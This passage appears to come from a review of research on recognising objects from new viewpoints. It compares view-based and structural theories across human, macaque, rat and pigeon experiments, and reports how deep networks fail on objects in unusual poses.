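| Flat wire, 0° | 0.827, 0.346 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Linear combination handles all three views of the bent wire equally well, while the tuned units respond strongly to views between the stored ones and weakly to views beyond them. Both methods have trouble with the lure, a flat wire. Its image is also an exact combination of the two stored views, so linear combination rejects it only if the system also checks the last condition on a and b. The tuned units score the lure higher than the true view at 30 degrees, so no threshold can accept that view and reject the lure. Tuned units tolerate small deformations for the same reason that they tolerate small turns.

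### The experiment of Bülthoff and Edelman

Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman published an experiment in 1992 that tested these differences in people. The objects were computer-generated shapes like bent wires, which hide very little of themselves at any angle. In training, each person saw the target from two viewpoints 75 degrees apart on a horizontal circle around it. At each viewpoint the camera swung back and forth by 15 degrees to either side, which gave a strong impression of depth. In the test, participants saw single still pictures of the target or similar objects and pressed a button to say whether each showed the target. They got no feedback on their answers.

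The target appeared in three kinds of new view. Interpolated views lay on the 75-degree arc between the training viewpoints. Extrapolated views lay on the remaining 285 degrees of the same circle. Off-axis views lay on a circle at right angles to it, which passed through one of the training viewpoints. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the training viewpoints one above the other, on a vertical circle. Bülthoff and colleagues give the mean error rates:

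| Training viewpoints | Interpolated | Extrapolated | Off-axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a horizontal circle | 9.4% | 17.8% | 26.9% |
| On a vertical circle | 17.9% | 35.1% | 21.7% |

A system with an accurate three-dimensional model of the target would do equally well on interpolated, extrapolated and off-axis views, and so would the version of linear combination that mixes heights with sideways positions. The basic version predicts equal success on interpolated and extrapolated views and failure on off-axis ones. People contradicted all of these predictions by making about twice as many errors on extrapolated views as on interpolated ones in both arrangements. View interpolation predicts that difference, and a simulation with Poggio and Edelman's network produced a similar pattern. The error rates are for pictures of the target, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would lower them all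 but would not explain why they differ.

View interpolation fits the second row less naturally, because off-axis views were easier than extrapolated ones after vertical training. In both arrangements, people did better with new viewpoints to the side of the training views than with those above or below them. The network can reproduce this if it weights horizontal and vertical image differences separately, but the simple formula has no such weights and does not predict the reversal.

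People might have failed because still pictures contain too little depth information. In a related experiment, Edelman and Bülthoff found that adding depth information reduced errors but did not make recognition view-invariant. They tested new views at 10-degree steps, up to 120 degrees from the centre of the training sequence. The mean error rate was 14.0% with ordinary pictures and 8.1% when each eye saw its own image, which adds strong depth information. Errors still depended on the angle in both conditions, even in the last session.

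In another experiment, seventeen people learned objects from a single view and then sorted briefly shown pictures into two classes. They made almost no errors when the object rotated in the picture plane or stretched and sheared in depth, but many more when it rotated in depth. This favours a mechanism that compares images, such as the tuned units, over one that checks whether the object has kept its exact shape.

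### Unusual wires and distinctive parts

*Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) raises the objection that bent wires lack the information people normally use to recognize objects. The wires have no distinctive geons, and an accidental alignment can make one look like an arrow from one angle and something else from another. On this account, errors increase with rotation angle because larger rotations are more likely to change these chance resemblances. Half-turns fit the argument because they impair recognition only slightly and often produce a near mirror image.

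How well people recognise an object from a new angle depends partly on its shape. Irvin Rock and Joseph DiVita found in 1987 that recognition of bent wires fell to chance after a turn of about 40 degrees. When Martha Farah and colleagues filled in Rock's wires with a smooth clay surface, so that they looked like potato crisps, people recognised them much more accurately after similar turns. *The importance of symmetry and virtual views in three-dimensional object recognition* (1994) reports that people who have seen one view of an object recognise new views more easily if the object is symmetric. Its explanation is still view-based, with the mirror image of the one stored view acting as a second, "virtual" view.

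Biederman and Gerhardstein tested the objection by replacing the middle segment of each of ten bent wires with a different geon. Rotation then impaired recognition much less. Tarr and Bülthoff replied that people could rely on a distinctive part because the set was small and known in advance. Biederman and Moshe Bar then used new two-part objects and showed each sequence only once, so nobody could predict what might change. People saw two objects in succession and judged whether they were the same. Different objects differed either in one geon, such as a straight cylinder against a curved one, or in a measured quantity, such as the cylinder's length. The researchers made the two kinds of difference equally easy to see when the objects faced the same way. Rotations averaging 57 degrees raised error rates by 2% for geon differences and by 44% for measured ones, where people did worse than if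 they had guessed.

This is strong evidence that distinctive parts help people recognize unfamiliar objects, but it does not show that recognition then becomes fully view-invariant. In *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, William Hayward and Michael Tarr met all three of Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions. Their participants were still slower and less accurate the further the viewpoint moved, both when naming objects and when matching them. *Object recognition under sequential viewing conditions* (1994) also found view effects with line drawings of familiar objects, so these effects are not confined to invented shapes.

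Biederman attributes part of the drop in performance with rotated objects to the method. In a matching task, two identical pictures in the same place produce no change on the screen, so people can answer "same" without recognising anything. This makes unrotated trials too easy and exaggerates the effect of rotation. Biederman and Bar moved the second picture to a new position on every trial, which greatly reduced the drop. The drop was larger when the distinctive parts were blurred or barely visible. But Biederman accepts that a small drop often remains even when the parts are distinctive.

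### Where the dispute ended

By 2001 the two sides agreed on several points. Both found that changing the viewpoint impaired recognition slightly for objects with distinctive parts and greatly for objects without them. Biederman wrote that "All theories are view-based", because the structural theory also needs several descriptions of an object whose visible parts change. Bülthoff and colleagues had accepted in 1994 that people often categorise objects equally well from all angles, but usually depend on viewpoint when picking out one individual among similar ones. They added that storing many views of a familiar category would make performance look view-invariant. Biederman treated faces as an exception that people probably recognise by measured detail.

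The remaining disagreement was about what the stored description contains. Biederman argued that a person who sees a new object can immediately describe it as a cylinder on a wedge and say how it differs from another object, and that a list of measured positions does not explain this ability. He also pointed out that Poggio and Edelman's network must be given the corners of a wire in the right order, and that they did not specify how the brain would find that order. The structural theory's network linked the features of each part by making their units fire in step, and Biederman conceded that this might be too slow for recognition within a tenth of a second.

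Others doubted that better experiments of the same kind could settle the matter. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, note that most researchers had explained the conflicting results by properties of the visual system, and turn to the demands of the task. Any recogniser may need many more stored views to reject a hard lure than an easy one. *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* (2007) argues that a system with stored views can reach the best performance that the images allow, provided it combines the evidence well. Comparing people's scores with those of a system that has three-dimensional models therefore cannot reveal whether people use stored views or such models. The pattern of errors is more informative but not decisive, because an inaccurate three-dimensional model built from two views would probably also be worst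 on the sides that those views showed least.

### Which predictions apply to a trained network

A network trained on images starts with pixels, so it does not have the matched points that linear combination requires. Adding 0.577 times one photograph of the wire to 0.577 times another gives a double exposure of two faint wires, not a picture of one wire at 30 degrees. To use Ullman and Basri's result, a network would first have to learn to extract something like the beads' positions.

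Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the classical theories on networks. They generated 10,000 wire objects with eight corners each and trained networks to name the individual object. The training views were all rotations about the vertical axis, while the tests covered all three axes. With one or two training views spaced evenly around the circle, the networks recognised only images close to those views. With three or more, they recognised views between the training angles much better than a system that looks up the nearest stored view.

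The spacing of training views matters when comparing these networks with people. Two evenly spaced views are half a turn apart, while Bülthoff and Edelman's participants saw two views 75 degrees apart, with some movement around each. Networks trained at −15 and 15 degrees offer a closer comparison. Their accuracy was higher at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are equally far from the nearest training view. Accuracy was also limited beyond the trained range and lower still for rotations about new axes. People trained on views along a horizontal circle likewise made the fewest errors between the training views, more beyond them, and the most on rotations about new axes.

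These results rule out a full three-dimensional model, which should recognize an object from any side after a few views. They also count against pure linear combination, which should extrapolate about the trained axis as well as it interpolates. The pattern held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for untextured models of chairs. It also held when the networks received the coordinates of the wire's corners instead of an image, so the difficulty of getting positions from pixels cannot fully explain it.

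View interpolation predicts the order correctly but not the effect of training on more objects. In Poggio and Edelman's scheme, each object has its own tuned units, so learning more objects should not help with any one of them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks generalised better to new views as the number of training objects grew from 10 to 10,000. Some of what the networks learned must therefore apply across objects, much as templates from one class of objects helped Leibo and colleagues' model with new members of that class. Biederman's geons are also shared across objects, but the experiment does not show that the networks learned parts or nonaccidental properties.

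A stretcher and a matchstick have different parts. If a network trained on photographs represents parts and their relations, as in the structural theory, it should still tell the two apart after they are rotated, as long as their main parts stay visible. If it relies on stored views, it should begin to confuse them at angles photographers seldom choose.

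## How monkeys, rats and pigeons handle new views

People who had learned to recognize a bent wire from a few angles made more errors as it turned away from those angles. Monkeys do the same with similar wires, and pigeons that have seen a solid shape from one side are much worse at recognizing it when it turns. Newborn chicks may be an exception, since they recognized an object at new angles after growing up with one narrow range of views. The other animals have mostly needed more experience to do this, either with the same object from several sides or with many objects of the same kind.

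### Monkeys and wire objects

In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* (1995), Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio report that monkeys that had learned a wire object from a single view recognised that view best and did steadily worse as the object turned away from it. Monkeys that learned two views 90 degrees apart also recognised the views in between. When the two views were 160 degrees apart, the monkeys recognised a range of views around each one, with a gap in the middle. After learning three to five views, they usually recognised the object equally well all the way round one axis.

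The researchers then recorded from cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, mostly with objects the monkeys could already recognise from every side. Each block of trials began with a target rocking 15 degrees either way around one view. The monkey then saw still pictures and pressed one lever for the target, whatever its angle, and another for any of 60 to 120 other objects. In training, one monkey completed about 757,000 trials and the other about 1.15 million.

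Of 970 cells, 796 responded to at least one image. Sixty-one of these responded most strongly to one view of a learned object, or in some cases two, and their responses weakened as the object turned away from the preferred view. Only three responded to a particular object from every side. The view-tuned cells responded weakly to other wire objects, even those that shared a conspicuous V-shaped corner with the target, so a single corner does not explain their tuning. Logothetis and colleagues accept that some simpler combination of features might explain it.

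These cells resemble the tuned units in Poggio and Edelman's network, and a short calculation connects them to the monkeys' behaviour. On average, a cell's response fell off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 29 degrees. At d degrees from the best view, the response is therefore about

exp(−d² / (2 × 29²))

of its peak. Halfway between two views 90 degrees apart, a cell tuned to either view responds at 30% of its peak, which makes 60% for the pair. Halfway between two views 160 degrees apart, each cell responds at only 2%. Cells of this width can bridge the smaller gap but not the larger one, and the monkeys showed the same limit. The calculation assumes that recognition depends on a simple sum of responses, which the recordings did not test.

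A weighted sum over many view-tuned cells would be enough for the monkeys to recognise their training objects from every side, so they did not need invariant cells. The three invariant cells may compute such a sum, but three cells from two animals are weak evidence for this.

The monkeys were at first view-dependent for objects turned in the picture plane too, but within a few sessions, and without feedback, they often became almost invariant to these turns. Their recognition of objects turned in depth barely changed over as many as 15 sessions. This difference fits the geometry, since a turn in the picture plane only rotates the image, while a turn in depth can change its shape and hide or reveal parts of the object.

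### How much a population of cells tolerates

A more recent macaque study, *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* (2025), measured tolerance across whole groups of cells. Two monkeys saw sets of four similar objects, each from four angles 30 degrees apart. With some sets, the monkeys had to learn to treat different views of an object as the same, which took 20 to 30 days. With other sets, they only became familiar with the individual pictures, which took a day or two. The researchers then trained a classifier to pick out one object from the cells' responses at one angle and tested it at the others.

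For objects whose views the monkeys had learned to link, the classifier did better than chance at view differences of 30, 60 and 90 degrees when it used cells from TE, the front part of the inferior temporal cortex. With cells from TEO, the part behind it, the classifier did so only at 30 degrees. Linking the views also made the information available sooner. At a 30-degree difference, it appeared in TE about 130 milliseconds after the picture, compared with 330 milliseconds for objects that were merely familiar.

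The effect was small, however. The study measured discrimination with d′, where 0 means chance. At the angle used to train the classifier, d′ for TE was about 2.5, which corresponds to accepting the right object 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. At 30 degrees from that angle, d′ fell to about 0.28, which could mean accepting the right object 30% of the time and a wrong one 21%. The result at 90 degrees was significant only when the researchers pooled the two monkeys. So these cells' tolerance to changes in view fades quickly, even though the monkeys had seen every view.

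Monkeys may not need to link different views of an object explicitly. The study cites behavioural work in which monkeys could recognise objects across changes in viewing angle of up to 60 degrees after learning only to tell similar objects apart at each of several angles.

### Faces

For a long time the best evidence of view-invariant cells was for faces, and Booth and Rolls (1998) noted that there was less for objects. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* (2026) still describes neurons in this region as tolerant of changes in position, size and contrast, but tolerant of changes in view only "in some cases".

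The clearest of those cases comes from Freiwald and Tsao's *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System* (2010). Brain scans had shown that macaques have six small areas that respond mainly to faces. Freiwald and Tsao recorded from four of them while two monkeys looked at pictures of 25 people's heads, each seen from eight directions, including the back.

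In the two middle areas, ML and MF, cells responded to heads facing particular ways. A cell that responded to left profiles might not respond to right ones. Further forward, in area AL, cells responded similarly to mirror-image views. Of 57 AL cells that the researchers tested with heads at many angles, 43 had two response peaks, at mirror-symmetric angles. Furthest forward, in AM, the direction of the head made little difference. As a group, the AM cells' response to one person's left profile was more like their response to the same person looking up than their response to another person's left profile. The share of cells that distinguished between individuals rose from 19% in the middle areas to 45% in AL and 73% in AM.

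Freiwald and Tsao proposed that AL cells combine signals for mirror-image views from the middle areas, and that AM cells then combine all views of one person. The timing fits this order, with cells beginning to respond after an average of 88 milliseconds in the middle areas, 104 in AL and 124 in AM.

The monkeys had never met the people in the pictures, so they can't have learned their heads from several sides in daily life. But they had seen other faces, and all faces have roughly the same three-dimensional shape. Leibo and colleagues' simulations showed why that helps, because templates from some faces made their model tolerant to rotations of new faces. The AM cells are therefore good evidence of near-invariance within a familiar class, but give little reason to expect it for an arbitrary new object.

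Later work has changed the interpretation of the middle step. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024) found AL's mirror-symmetric pattern in the last layers of networks trained to recognise objects. As a network learns to tell apart objects with matching left and right sides, its later convolutional layers begin to respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored pattern of activity. Units that add up activity across the whole picture then respond equally to both versions. The same happened with several kinds of symmetric object besides faces, so mirror-symmetric tuning needs no face-specific mechanism. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) adds that some researchers attribute the evidence for this tuning to simple image properties. A profile and its mirror image do have the same brightness, size and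 contrast. This objection is weaker for AM, where cells also generalised between views that are not mirror images.

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) undermines a more basic assumption, that each cell encodes the same features throughout its response. The researchers showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects while recording from ML and AM. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, cells responded to the features that distinguish faces from other objects. Then, in under 20 milliseconds, the effect of those features reversed in 62% of ML cells, and the cells began to respond to finer differences between individual faces. The effect also reversed in 57% of AM cells, somewhat later than in ML.

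Tuning to viewpoint also seems to change during a response, so a tuning curve averaged over the whole response may mix different codes. Freiwald and Tsao found that AL and AM distinguished individuals across views better as time passed, while ML and MF did not improve.

By 2014, a classifier could identify an object's category about as well from the best networks trained on photographs as from recordings of macaque cells. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys saw 1,960 computer-made pictures for a tenth of a second each. The pictures showed 49 objects from seven categories, turned to any angle, on unrelated backgrounds. The classifier had learned from pictures of the same objects in other poses, so the result is only weak evidence about recognizing objects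 seen from one side only.

### Rats and two three-lobed objects

The best-known evidence on rats comes from Zoccolan and colleagues, who trained six rats to tell apart two computer-generated objects, each with three lobes. A rat licked a sensor to make one object appear, then licked a tube on the left or right to identify it. A correct answer earned flavoured milk.

The rats first learned a single front view of each object. The researchers then varied either the size, from 40 down to 15 degrees of the visual field, or the viewpoint, up to 60 degrees to each side, but never both, which made 14 trained pictures of each object. The test added the other 40 combinations of the six sizes and nine viewpoints. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) report in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* that the rats averaged about 70% correct on those 40, where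 guessing gives 50%. Accuracy declined as the pictures became less like the trained ones.

Rats scored above chance the first time they saw each new picture and did not improve with repetition. With the light in new positions, they scored about 75%.

The main test only paired familiar angles with unfamiliar sizes, though. The rats saw new viewpoints only in the last stage, when the researchers tilted the objects by 10 or 20 degrees towards or away from them. Accuracy stayed above chance and close to its level without the tilt. The experiment shows that rats can recognise objects after small tilts and at familiar angles in new sizes, but it did not test a large turn to an unfamiliar side.

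### How demanding the rat tasks are

Zoccolan and colleagues argued that the rats could not have succeeded by comparing pictures, because two pictures of the same object differed, on average, almost twice as much as pictures of the two objects at the same size and angle. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, tested how much processing the task needs. They fitted a linear read-out to the 14 trained pictures of each object and tested it on the other 40. Read-outs from the first layers of two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, were almost perfect. A read-out from the raw pixels scored 89%, well above the rats.

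Both results can be true because a weighted sum of pixels can succeed where matching each new picture to the nearest stored one fails. Training can give weight only to the few pixels that differ reliably between the objects. Success at the rats' task therefore doesn't imply an invariant representation.

How the rats' accuracy varied across combinations of size and angle was more informative than their average accuracy. The networks' first layer accounted for only about 35% to 50% of this variation, while later convolutional layers accounted for more than 80%. The final, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before, added nothing. Rats also learned to pick out videos of rats from videos of other moving things, and the networks needed their middle layers to match the rats on this task. Vinken and Op de Beeck concluded that no task rats had performed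 so far required the highest layers, though they added that harder tasks might.

Muratore and colleagues reply that the networks had an easier task than the rats. Rats have blurry vision, and they moved their heads during the experiment, which shifted and tilted the image on the eye. The team blurred the images, added noise, and shifted and tilted them to match. The first layers of VGG-16 then performed almost at chance, and the network reached the rats' average only between the 6th and 8th of its 13 convolutional layers. Without these changes, the first layer again did better than the rats, as Vinken and Op de Beeck had found.

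This makes the task harder than it first looked, but the task still does not test learned object knowledge. The deepest convolutional layers of a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced the rats' pattern of accuracy equally well, with a correlation of about 0.8, while an untrained network of similar size without convolution could not. Sliding filters and pooling, without learning, are therefore enough to account for how rats cope with these sizes and angles.

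More difficult pictures did require a trained network. In another experiment, rats saw the same two objects behind masks with randomly placed holes, and their accuracy hardly dropped. Only the last layers of VGG-16 did as well. Other rats learned to recognise a three-lobed "tripod" among other shapes, then judged randomly distorted tripods that were either solid or outlined. They classified about 20% of each form as tripods. Layers 10 and 11 of the network classified fewer than 20% of the solid shapes but about 80% of the outlines as tripods, and only the final layers gave similar results for both. These results show that rats recognise shape under difficult conditions, but masking an object or drawing its outline does not change the viewpoint.

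The masks also showed which parts of an object the rats relied on, because covering those parts caused mistakes. Muratore and colleagues compared these parts across eight versions of the tripod that varied in size, position, tilt or rotation in depth. When they reversed each change to line the versions up, the important regions overlapped by about 30% for individual rats, about 60% for an ideal observer that had stored all the versions, and never more than 20% for the network. Without this alignment, the rats' overlap was almost zero, so they were not simply watching one part of the screen.

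This is the best evidence that rats use the same parts of an object as its appearance changes. However, it comes from a single object, and rotation in depth was only one of the four kinds of change. A different network might also match the rats more closely than VGG-16 does.

Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, gave the same pictures to 11 rats and 45 people. The target had a concave body with three spheres in a horizontal row, and the wrong object had a convex body with the spheres out of line. After training on one pair of objects and slight variations of it, both species chose between new pictures that varied in rotation, size, position and lighting. On most of these trials the rats received rewards at random, so they could not learn the answers from the rewards. People averaged 94.3% and rats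 62.3%, or 0.89 and 0.25 on the scale where chance is 0. The rats scored 58.6% when the researchers combined rotations about three axes.

People and rats made largely different errors. Their accuracies across pairs of pictures correlated at 0.18, while the reliability of the data allowed a maximum of about 0.60. People did better on pairs that only the later layers of a network could separate, and rats did better on pairs that the early layers could. Convolutional layers towards the end of the network fitted the rats best, but 13 layers together predicted the rats' results with a correlation of only about 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the difference in brightness between the two pictures. Brightness can't explain everything the rats did, since they stayed above chance during training even when the usual difference in brightness disappeared or reversed. Still, the brightness result suggests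 that comparing rats with a network's layers is a poor way to measure how advanced their vision is.

### Pigeons and the value of repeated features

Pigeons do not become view-invariant after learning an object from one view, but they can after training on several views. Soto and Wasserman (2015), in *Promoting rotational-invariance in object recognition despite experience with only a single view*, explain this with their Common Elements Model, in which a picture activates a set of elements that each represent a visual property. Some properties, such as a curved edge, appear in most views of an object, while others appear in only one. Each time the bird answers, the links between the active elements and the answer change in proportion to the error. Links from properties that recur across views are updated more often, so those properties come to control the bird's choice.

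A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose every view activates one common element with weight c and one element of its own with weight s. All weights start at zero, and each trial raises the two active weights by the same fraction of the remaining error, 1 − c − s. With n views, every increase in c comes with an equal increase in one of the n separate weights, so c = n × s. Learning stops when c + s = 1, which gives

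c = n / (n + 1).

After training on one view, c is 0.5, so a new view that shares only the common element gets half the full response. After three views, c is 0.75. The order of the views does not matter, so the birds don't need to see them in quick succession.

The model predicts, surprisingly, that any practice that repeats the lasting features should help, even if the bird never sees another side of the object. Soto and Wasserman tested this with eight pigeons and four of Biederman's geons, which were an arch, a barrel, a horn and a wedge. Four birds learned to identify a single view of each. The other four learned 27 versions of that same view, resized, turned in the picture plane or slanted sideways. These changes alter lengths and angles but keep straight edges straight and parallel edges parallel. The researchers chose versions that would make a simple image comparison perform worse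 on new views, so greater similarity to the test pictures could not explain any benefit.

The birds then saw 11 new views of each object and chose among four answers, so chance was 25%. Birds that had learned one version scored 47%, and those that had learned 27 scored 56%. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. Thirty-eight students showed the same benefit in their response times.

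The altered copies did not show the objects' hidden sides, so the birds can't have learned from them what those sides looked like. According to Soto and Wasserman, the birds learned which visible features were reliable. The method should help less with bent wires, which differ mainly in the lengths and angles that the altered copies change. Even with the extra practice, the pigeons stayed far below the 85% they had to reach in training, so their recognition was tolerant of new views but not invariant.

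### Which animals are invariant, and after what experience

Ranking the species by their scores would be misleading because their tasks differed. Monkeys had up to a million trials and had to reject dozens of similar wires, while Zoccolan and colleagues' rats only had to tell two objects apart. The pigeons' geons differed in the kind of parts that also make recognition easier for people. No animal in these experiments saw an arbitrary new object from one side and then recognised it equally well from all the others.

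| Animal and objects | Earlier experience | Recognition at new views |
|---|---|---|
| Macaques, wires | One view | View-dependent |
| Macaques, wires | Three to five views | Usually invariant around one axis |
| Macaques, new people's faces | Other faces, in amounts nobody controlled | Nearly invariant in AM cells, with behaviour not tested |
| Rats, two three-lobed objects | Nine viewpoints at one size | Tolerant of tilts up to 20 degrees |
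| Rats, concave and convex objects | One pair with small changes | Weakly tolerant |
| Pigeons, geons | One view | Weakly tolerant |
| Pigeons, geons | 27 altered copies of one view | Somewhat more tolerant |
| Pigeons, various objects | Several views | Invariant, according to Soto and Wasserman |

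## View dependence in networks trained on photographs

In 2016, convolutional networks trained on photographs seemed to recognize objects from new viewpoints about as well as people who saw each picture only briefly. In 2018, a network of the same kind correctly named familiar objects in only about 3% of random poses. Much of the difference arises because the 2016 experimenters trained a new read-out on rotated objects before testing it, while the 2018 experimenters used the network's own labels.

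### People and networks at a glance

*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) compared eight networks with 26 people on pictures of aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships, made from three-dimensional models. The pictures had seven levels of difficulty, with larger changes in size, position, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth at each level. Each picture was shown for 25 milliseconds, and a patch of visual noise followed 25 milliseconds later to cut short further processing in the brain. People then chose one of the five categories, so chance accuracy was 20%.

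On plain grey backgrounds, almost all the networks matched people at every level of difficulty. Natural backgrounds were harder, and only three networks kept up with people at the two hardest levels. The researchers also report that a network with 18 layers beat people at the hardest level. In the companion study with 89 people, the networks outscored people on natural backgrounds. People did about 20 points better at the hardest level when the researchers left out rotation in depth.

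The comparison favoured the networks because people had very little time and the networks had a read-out trained on 300 pictures of each category, which varied over the same range as the test pictures. Each category had only about 16 three-dimensional models, so the read-out had probably been trained on about 19 pictures of each test object, at various angles. It therefore only had to interpolate between known views of known objects, and the networks' own labels might still have been wrong for an object at an unfamiliar angle.

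### Random poses of familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested those labels directly. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million web photographs with 1,000 labels. They bought 30 detailed 3D models of objects found near roads, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light, and placed them on a grey background so that the surroundings gave no clue.

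The researchers first checked that the network could recognise the models. With each object upright, seen from 12 angles around the vertical axis and at three distances, Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet's test photographs. They then chose each object's three angles of rotation, position and distance at random. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of the random poses.

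For comparison, a network would score about 2.5% on this test if it recognised objects perfectly from any side, but only when they leaned at most 20 degrees forwards or backwards and at most 20 degrees to the left or right. The researchers drew each angle evenly from the full circle, so the chance that both leans fall within those limits is (40/360)², or 1.2%. It is equally likely that both angles are within 20 degrees of 180, which also leaves the object close to upright.

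The object's position and distance also lowered the score. Its centre always stayed in the picture, but parts of it could fall outside, and most correct answers were for objects close to the camera. People would also fail to recognise objects in some of the random poses, and Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of the effect of viewpoint alone.

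In a second experiment, the researchers started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one angle to a random value. The network failed 69% of the time after a turn about the vertical axis, and more than 80% of the time after a turn about either of the other two. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. The starting poses were random ones that the network happened to get right, so some were probably borderline, and the network may tolerate larger turns from an ordinary pose.

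Other networks failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, which was trained to locate objects in a different set of photographs, missed 75.5%. Inception-v3 also misclassified real photographs of objects in odd poses, and when the researchers copied those poses with their 3D models, it misclassified 98.3% of the copies.

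### Photographs taken to order

Computer-generated images might still contain some oddity that confuses a network. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by using real photographs taken at angles the photographers did not choose. Nearly 6,000 paid workers photographed objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly set one of 50 rotations, one of three camera angles and one of four rooms, then displayed a box with its front and top marked so the worker could turn the object to match. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

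Six networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on those 113 kinds than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets of photographs, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152, from 2016, recognised 29% of the objects, while seven people reached about 95% in a preliminary test.

It is less clear how much of this gap comes from viewpoint. For each kind of object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rotations, camera angles and rooms from best to worst, then averaged the scores at each rank across all kinds. The best and worst differed by 20 points for rotations, 15 for camera angles and 15 for rooms.

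Ranking exaggerates such differences, because the highest of several scores exceeds the lowest even when they differ only by chance. With about 160 photographs of each kind, each of the three camera angles has about 53. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would separate the best and worst angles by about 10 points. The total fall in accuracy on ObjectNet is large and well established, but these figures do not show how much of it is due to the object's angle.

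### Thirty-eight networks compared

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny tested whether newer and larger networks still failed. They used 38 networks and 17 computer-modelled objects, including a tank, a rocking chair and a fire engine. They turned each object about one axis at a time, choosing only axes that give unusual poses, so they tipped a truck over or stood it on end but did not turn it as if on a turntable. They then compared accuracy in these poses with accuracy within 10 degrees of upright.

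Every network did worse on the unusual poses, losing between 14.5 and 45.5 points, with an average loss of 29.5. It made little difference whether a network was convolutional or a vision transformer, or whether it had learned with or without labels.

Training on more photographs helped considerably. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, with about a million photographs, did worst, and those trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version, did better. The best were Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million photographs, and the SWAG family, trained on 3.6 billion. Other factors also mattered. SWAG did not beat Noisy Student despite its larger training set, and a smaller Noisy Student network, with 66 million weights instead of 480 million, only matched networks trained on ImageNet-21k. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, also did poorly for a network trained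 on 400 million examples, perhaps because it had no further training on ImageNet's labels.

For most networks, turning an object in the picture plane while the background stayed upright reduced accuracy almost as much as turning it in depth. For turns in depth, accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees, probably because a half-turn preserves more of the familiar outline, upside down or mirrored. Turning an object about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points.

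Noisy Student's training included rotation augmentation, which rotates some training pictures and keeps their labels. SWAG's training only cropped and flipped pictures. The Noisy Student networks were very robust to rotation of the whole picture, including the background. They still lost accuracy when only the object rotated in the picture plane, and lost more when it rotated in depth. Abbas and Deny suggest that the augmentation explains the robustness to whole-picture rotation, although the networks they compared also differed in other ways. Rotating a photograph doesn't show hidden parts of an object, such as the underside of a truck, so there is no reason to expect it to make networks robust to rotation in depth.

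Several changes together lowered accuracy more than any one of them alone. If a network recognises 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones, and the two effects are independent, it should recognise 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of objects that are both turned and shrunken. This rule fitted most of the networks. When objects were both turned about three axes and shrunken, the networks' accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points, though the best network still reached 75%.

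The networks did much better on real objects filmed by people walking around them. Their average accuracy on 10,000 frames from such videos was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same 10 kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large collections did about equally well on both. People walking around a chair mostly see it upright from the side, so the videos probably contain few of the poses that lowered accuracy on the computer-made pictures.

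### Where the failure comes from

Photographers tend to choose a few angles. Someone photographing a bus usually stands on the pavement and shows its side or front, because the picture is for other people to look at. A classifier's training then averages its error over the photographs it receives. For one photograph, the usual measure of error is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the share of the network's confidence that goes to the correct label. If a fraction q(v) of the photographs show viewpoint v, the total is the sum over all viewpoints of q(v) times the average loss at v. A viewpoint that never occurs has q(v) = 0, so the network can be completely wrong about it at no cost.

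Rare views can contribute most of the training loss. Suppose that 99% of bus photographs show ordinary views, for which the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 1% show the roof, for which it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05. The ordinary views contribute 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 to the average cross-entropy loss, and the roof views contribute 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.03. Training would then mostly push the network to recognise buses from roof views.

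Huge collections may help partly because they include rare views. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs per label, so a view that occurs once in 10,000 photographs is probably missing. A collection 250 times as large, with the same mix of subjects, would contain about 30 examples of that view.

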